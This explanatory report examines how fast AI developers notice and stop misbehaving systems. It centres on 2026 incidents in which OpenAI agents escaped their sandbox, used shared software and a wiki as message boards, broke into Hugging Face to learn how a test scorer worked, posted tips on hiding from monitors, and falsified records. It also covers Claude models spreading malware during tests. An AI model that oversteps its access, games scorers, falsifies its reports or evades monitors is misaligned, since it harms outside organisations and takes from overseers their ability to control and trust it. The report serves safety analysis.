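Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80% of cases, giving 80 flags. A newer model might draw only 40 flags because it misbehaves 50 times and the monitor still catches 80%, or because it misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches only 40%. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was also better at staying within its limits, so the first explanation is plausible. But as a model's reasoning gets harder to read, a low number of flags becomes weaker evidence that it is behaving well.

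### The faults that nobody finds

Observed stumbles prove that some faulty systems fail visibly, but not that all of them do. The survey of young children has the same problem, because parents can report only the deceptions they noticed.

To see how much this matters, let $f$ be the share of systems that are faulty and $s$ the share of faulty systems that give themselves away in tests. If sound systems always pass, the chance that a system is faulty even though it has passed is

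$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{f(1-s)}{1-fs}$$

If a fifth of all systems are faulty and tests expose 80% of the faulty ones, a system that passes has about a 5% chance of being faulty. If tests expose only 20% of the faulty ones, the chance is about 17%, barely lower than before the tests.

Developers can't work out $s$ by counting the faults they have found. If they found ten, there may have been ten faulty systems, all of which the tests caught, or a hundred, of which the tests missed 90. Finding the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra adds one to the count but doesn't show how many faulty models passed.

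Researchers can estimate $s$ by creating a fault on purpose and checking whether testers find it. In similar experiments by OpenAI, testers told Astra to evade its monitors and then checked whether the monitors detected it. The results suggest that $s$ may fall as models gain more control over what they reveal. But a model that hides something on instruction may behave differently from one that does so without being told to.

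A safe system would also pass its tests, so good behaviour is not a reason for suspicion. In both examples, passing made a fault less likely. But a series of early, obvious failures does not guarantee that the next failure will be early and obvious too.

### Learning about deception from text

Goertzel imagined a system that finds out from its own experience what people object to. A pretrained language model has already been trained on text about this, including laws, complaints and advice columns. That text also includes accounts of spies, swindlers and unfaithful spouses, and stories in which an AI deceives its makers. It may even include Bostrom's description of the treacherous turn. The model doesn't have to get caught to learn that revealing an unpopular goal can have bad consequences.

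A model can also learn something about how deception works. To predict what a liar in a novel will say next, it has to keep track of what the liar knows and what the listener believes. The naive phase falls within pretraining, so a model could enter Bostrom's intermediate stage soon after it starts to act. That would leave little time for the stumble that Goertzel expected.

But knowing about deception doesn't give a system a reason to deceive. The same text describes human values in great detail, which supports Goertzel's view that an AI could learn them. Keeping a deception going also takes skill. A deceptive system has to know which of its habits will give it away, and the models researchers tested in 2024 and 2025 were poor at predicting their own behaviour.

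A system may thus know about deception long before it can deceive well. GPT-6.1 Astra had presumably read a great deal about deception, but its false accounts still didn't fool its testers. This stage may be more useful to developers than the earlier one, when the system is still ignorant of deception, because by then it can do enough for its faults to be recognisable. The stage lasts only as long as developers get better at checking at least as fast as systems get better at hiding, and OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol suggests that developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning are falling behind.

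## How long do developers take to notice a problem and stop a system?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its testers found the model's faults before release. Developers have less time when a system is already doing something it shouldn't, and several incidents in 2026 show roughly how quickly they respond.

The best documented case is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools and work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent in its own virtual computer, but hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how to cheat on the test. OpenAI later published a timeline of the main events, so we can work out how long it took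 to notice, decide and halt.

### Two months of warnings

The problem started during training, when agents could install software from an internal store that ran on a program called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

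One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this at about the same time. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or its significance.

The next warning was a monitoring alert on 27 June, the day after agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working late on 4 July.

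This time OpenAI took stronger action. On 5 July, it took Artifactory offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Early the next day, it started a rebuilt version that blocked the agents' route to administrator rights. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), less than two days after the rebuilt version started running, agents reached the internet again.

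Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring would help with missed signs. But on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, responders knew within a day roughly what the agents were doing. They had time to stop the test but decided not to.

### From the alert to the last copy

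Once the agents were back on the internet, they organised themselves faster than people could have followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Within a few hours of the first post on a new message board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack. A person who spent ten seconds on each message or file would need about 24 eight-hour days to read them all.

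The agents obtained passwords and keys from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July and could run commands there later that day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, about one every 11 seconds.

An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access and six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them.

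Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. That was quick for people, especially since the alert came at 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. But in those hours agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of the machines running their virtual computers and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, which an intruder might use to stop further alerts.

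Stopping the test did not stop the model behind most of the attack. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its family of models. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, ten days after responders had begun to stop the test, the company found and shut down another saved version from the same family that was still in use. A large developer has no single control that shuts down every copy of a model, and it has to know where all the copies are before it can stop them.

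The hypothetical developers in the opening example took 12 days to notice a fault, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the system. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice that its agents were on the internet again, less than six hours to begin stopping them, and ten more days to shut down the last known copy. The first step of the final shutdown came nearly eight weeks after a team saw the first message board in late May.

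Hugging Face noticed much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company used AI to pick out worrying signals from routine activity, and that it detected and announced the intrusion in the same week. AI also helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the evidence contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, including at weekends.

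### How long it takes to understand a fault

Developers can stop a system without understanding it, but they need to know what went wrong before they can safely restart it. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already found a way to generate the right answers but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

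These explanations suggest different fixes. If agents are looking for answers, a developer can hide them better. Agents that are trying to fool a scorer may keep going even when they have the answers, so the developer also has to change what their training rewards. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its tests after fixing a security flaw, without understanding why its agents had exploited it.

The Decoder reports that METR estimates it could take weeks or months to fully investigate such an incident, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. A large training run takes about as long. A developer that starts training its next model before the investigation ends may train the same fault into it, but waiting for the results will put the model behind schedule.

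### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into simulated computers. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the exercises.

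The first of these cases happened in April, and Anthropic didn't notice it for about three months. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found all three cases among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

In one of the cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, too late to stop it from running on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords stolen from it to get further into the company's systems.

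Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports another case, in which OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant programming website, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating on tests and hiding from monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting these pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site, which suggests that OpenAI found out and shut the agents down. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

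In a newer case, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so they did no harm. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Developer began to halt it | Public learned of it |
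|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 July | August |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 19 July | 16 July |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April | 23–24 July | 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | By 7 September |
| Scripts to copy emails | A few weeks before disclosure | Not disclosed | Agent never ran them | 18 November |

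Delays were similar in a larger set of incidents. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, examined 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harmful things that nobody intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

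Companies usually stop an agent before they tell the public about the incident, so their median response time was probably shorter than 70 days. But the 70-day median also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered or disclosed. An incident that began in August 2026 could be on the list only if it was disclosed within weeks, and one that takes a year to be disclosed would still be missing. The median is likely to rise as slower cases are added.

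None of these agents redesigned itself or built a successor. Most were trying to get good scores, so the incidents are weak evidence of how quickly developers would notice a system that was secretly working on its own code. Such a system might hide its actions more carefully. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. The agents meant to fool the scorer, but false records would also delay anyone who relied on them to notice a problem.

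However, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Developers might notice similar behaviour sooner in a product with its normal safeguards on.

### Testing before release

Testing is the main opportunity to find a fault before it does harm, and competition has shortened the testing period. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. Better tools let testers do more in a week than they could in 2023, but some faults appear only after an agent has worked for days, or when many agents interact.

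A longer wait before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI never planned to release it. The model had learned during training to look for ways around the limits of its environment, and OpenAI later found that this behaviour had become more common as one of its training runs went on. Developers therefore need to test a model during training and before they use it themselves. OpenAI now says it will test for bad behaviour throughout a model's life, including in models it doesn't release.

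Testing is also risky. The break-ins at both companies happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, which testers can measure properly only if they let the models try to hack. *Safe Baby AGI* proposed keeping a young system confined while people watch it. OpenAI and Anthropic both intended to do this, but OpenAI's agents found flaws in the confinement, and Anthropic's confinement was open by mistake.

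### Reporting deadlines

Reporting laws limit how long a company may wait to tell the authorities about an incident it has discovered. California's law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but doesn't set a number of days. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act sets a deadline of 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Nolan mistakenly attributes the 15-day and two-day deadlines to Article 55.

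The American laws may not apply to incidents like these. Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Under California's law, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report about DseWiki, but not when it received the report.

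A 15-day reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI or Anthropic disclose their incidents sooner in July. OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic went public six days after it found its three cases. The 15 days begin only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never checks its records has nothing to report, and a deadline could discourage some companies from checking.

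Disclosure also tells other companies what to look for. Anthropic might not have found its own break-ins for months if OpenAI had kept quiet. If OpenAI had announced in May or June that its agents were using shared software to communicate, other developers could have checked for the same behaviour before the Hugging Face attack.

### Stopping first and asking later

Developers who are slow to decide can gain time by halting the system first and deciding what to do afterwards. In the opening example in which the system learned twice as fast, its developers noticed the fault three days before they would lose control, but then spent five days deciding what to do. Halting the system took one day, so if they had done that first, they would have stopped it with two days to spare and could have taken as long as they liked to decide.

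OpenAI has adopted a version of this rule. Its monitors now check models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also working on software that will stop a test if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

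This rule would have changed the decision of 27 June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The staff on call already knew it wasn't a false alarm, so they would have had to pause the test. Without such a rule, it is tempting to let a test continue until someone proves it is dangerous.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A day would be ample time under the new rule. But OpenAI made the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the attack, so its claim is stronger evidence that they would catch a repeat than that they would catch something new. The monitors also depend on readable reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

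### Pauses in training

A pause in training gives developers time to catch up while the model stays as it is. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI announced new security measures together with the pause in August. The pause covered reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test its security, and moved staff from other work to help. On 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it checked how models behaved in smaller runs.

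Anthropic also temporarily halted some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic described this as a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning.

These pauses show that leading developers can stop important work for weeks when they think they have to. But both companies acted after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Neither stopped all of its AI work, and pausing training doesn't stop agents that are already running.

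### Outside evaluators

Outsiders might raise the alarm when a company's own staff are too busy or too optimistic. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI and read records the company had never made public. They took no payment, but OpenAI limited what they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. Their review did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or its later loss of control over part of its own network.

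Critics told Nolan this was not enough. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access and must weigh that when deciding how hard to push. He wants dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they need. Wijk and colleagues are more positive, and note that OpenAI shared over a thousand complete records while it was still conducting its own investigation.

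In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Permanent evaluators would already know the systems when something went wrong, which could save days or weeks. But people inside OpenAI had already seen the message board by late May, so having evaluators there will shorten the response only if they can stop a system themselves or reach someone who will.

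### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also gain time by making the system learn more slowly. They can remove text about subjects such as weapons or escaping from a virtual machine before training. A system that can't learn a dangerous skill by reading may have to discover it by trial and error, which gives people a better chance of noticing its attempts.

Withholding knowledge from a system works best while the system has no other source for it, and the Hugging Face attack shows how quickly this protection can disappear. After the agents got onto the internet, some of them read the research paper and code behind ExploitGym and learned how the test was supposed to work. They shared what they found, so one agent's discovery soon reached hundreds of others.

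Much of what helps a system break into computers also helps it protect them, so removing that material from pretraining data can make the system worse at defence. OpenAI's pretraining plans therefore rely heavily on adding material, such as lessons about the harm that unauthorised access can do. The company also plans to filter more strictly for AI-generated training data that could teach a model to misbehave.

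### What stopping costs

The most obvious objection to rapid pauses is that most alerts turn out to be harmless. If $p$ is the chance that an alert is real, $L$ the damage a pause would prevent and $C$ the cost of pausing, a pause is worth its cost when

$$p \times L > C$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that pausing a test for a day costs \$200,000 and a break-in would cost \$50 million. Pausing makes sense whenever an alert has more than a 0.4% chance of being real. If one alert in a hundred is real, then for every hundred alerts the company spends \$20 million on pauses and avoids \$50 million in damage. But people who have sat through 99 false alarms may not take the next one seriously. Pausing a large training run also costs far more than pausing a test, so staff will need stronger evidence before they do it.

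Competition makes the decision to stop harder, because a company that stops alone takes all the losses, while its rivals benefit from any danger it avoids and can use the time to catch up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics can fairly reply that a company is most likely to cut corners in a close race, so such a commitment would be most useful then.

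A short pause sets a developer back less in a race than this suggests. METR estimates that task horizons double about every three months, so a two-week pause loses roughly a sixth of a doubling. A developer that skips the pause may also lose more time later. The Hugging Face attack delayed OpenAI's research anyway and occupied staff across the company.

A six-month pause would set a company back about two doublings, which few would accept unless their rivals paused too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed to be controlled. Hindustan Times sceptically remarks that the companies never seem to act on such calls. The summer's pauses partly answer this criticism, but each company decided on its own when to stop and restart.
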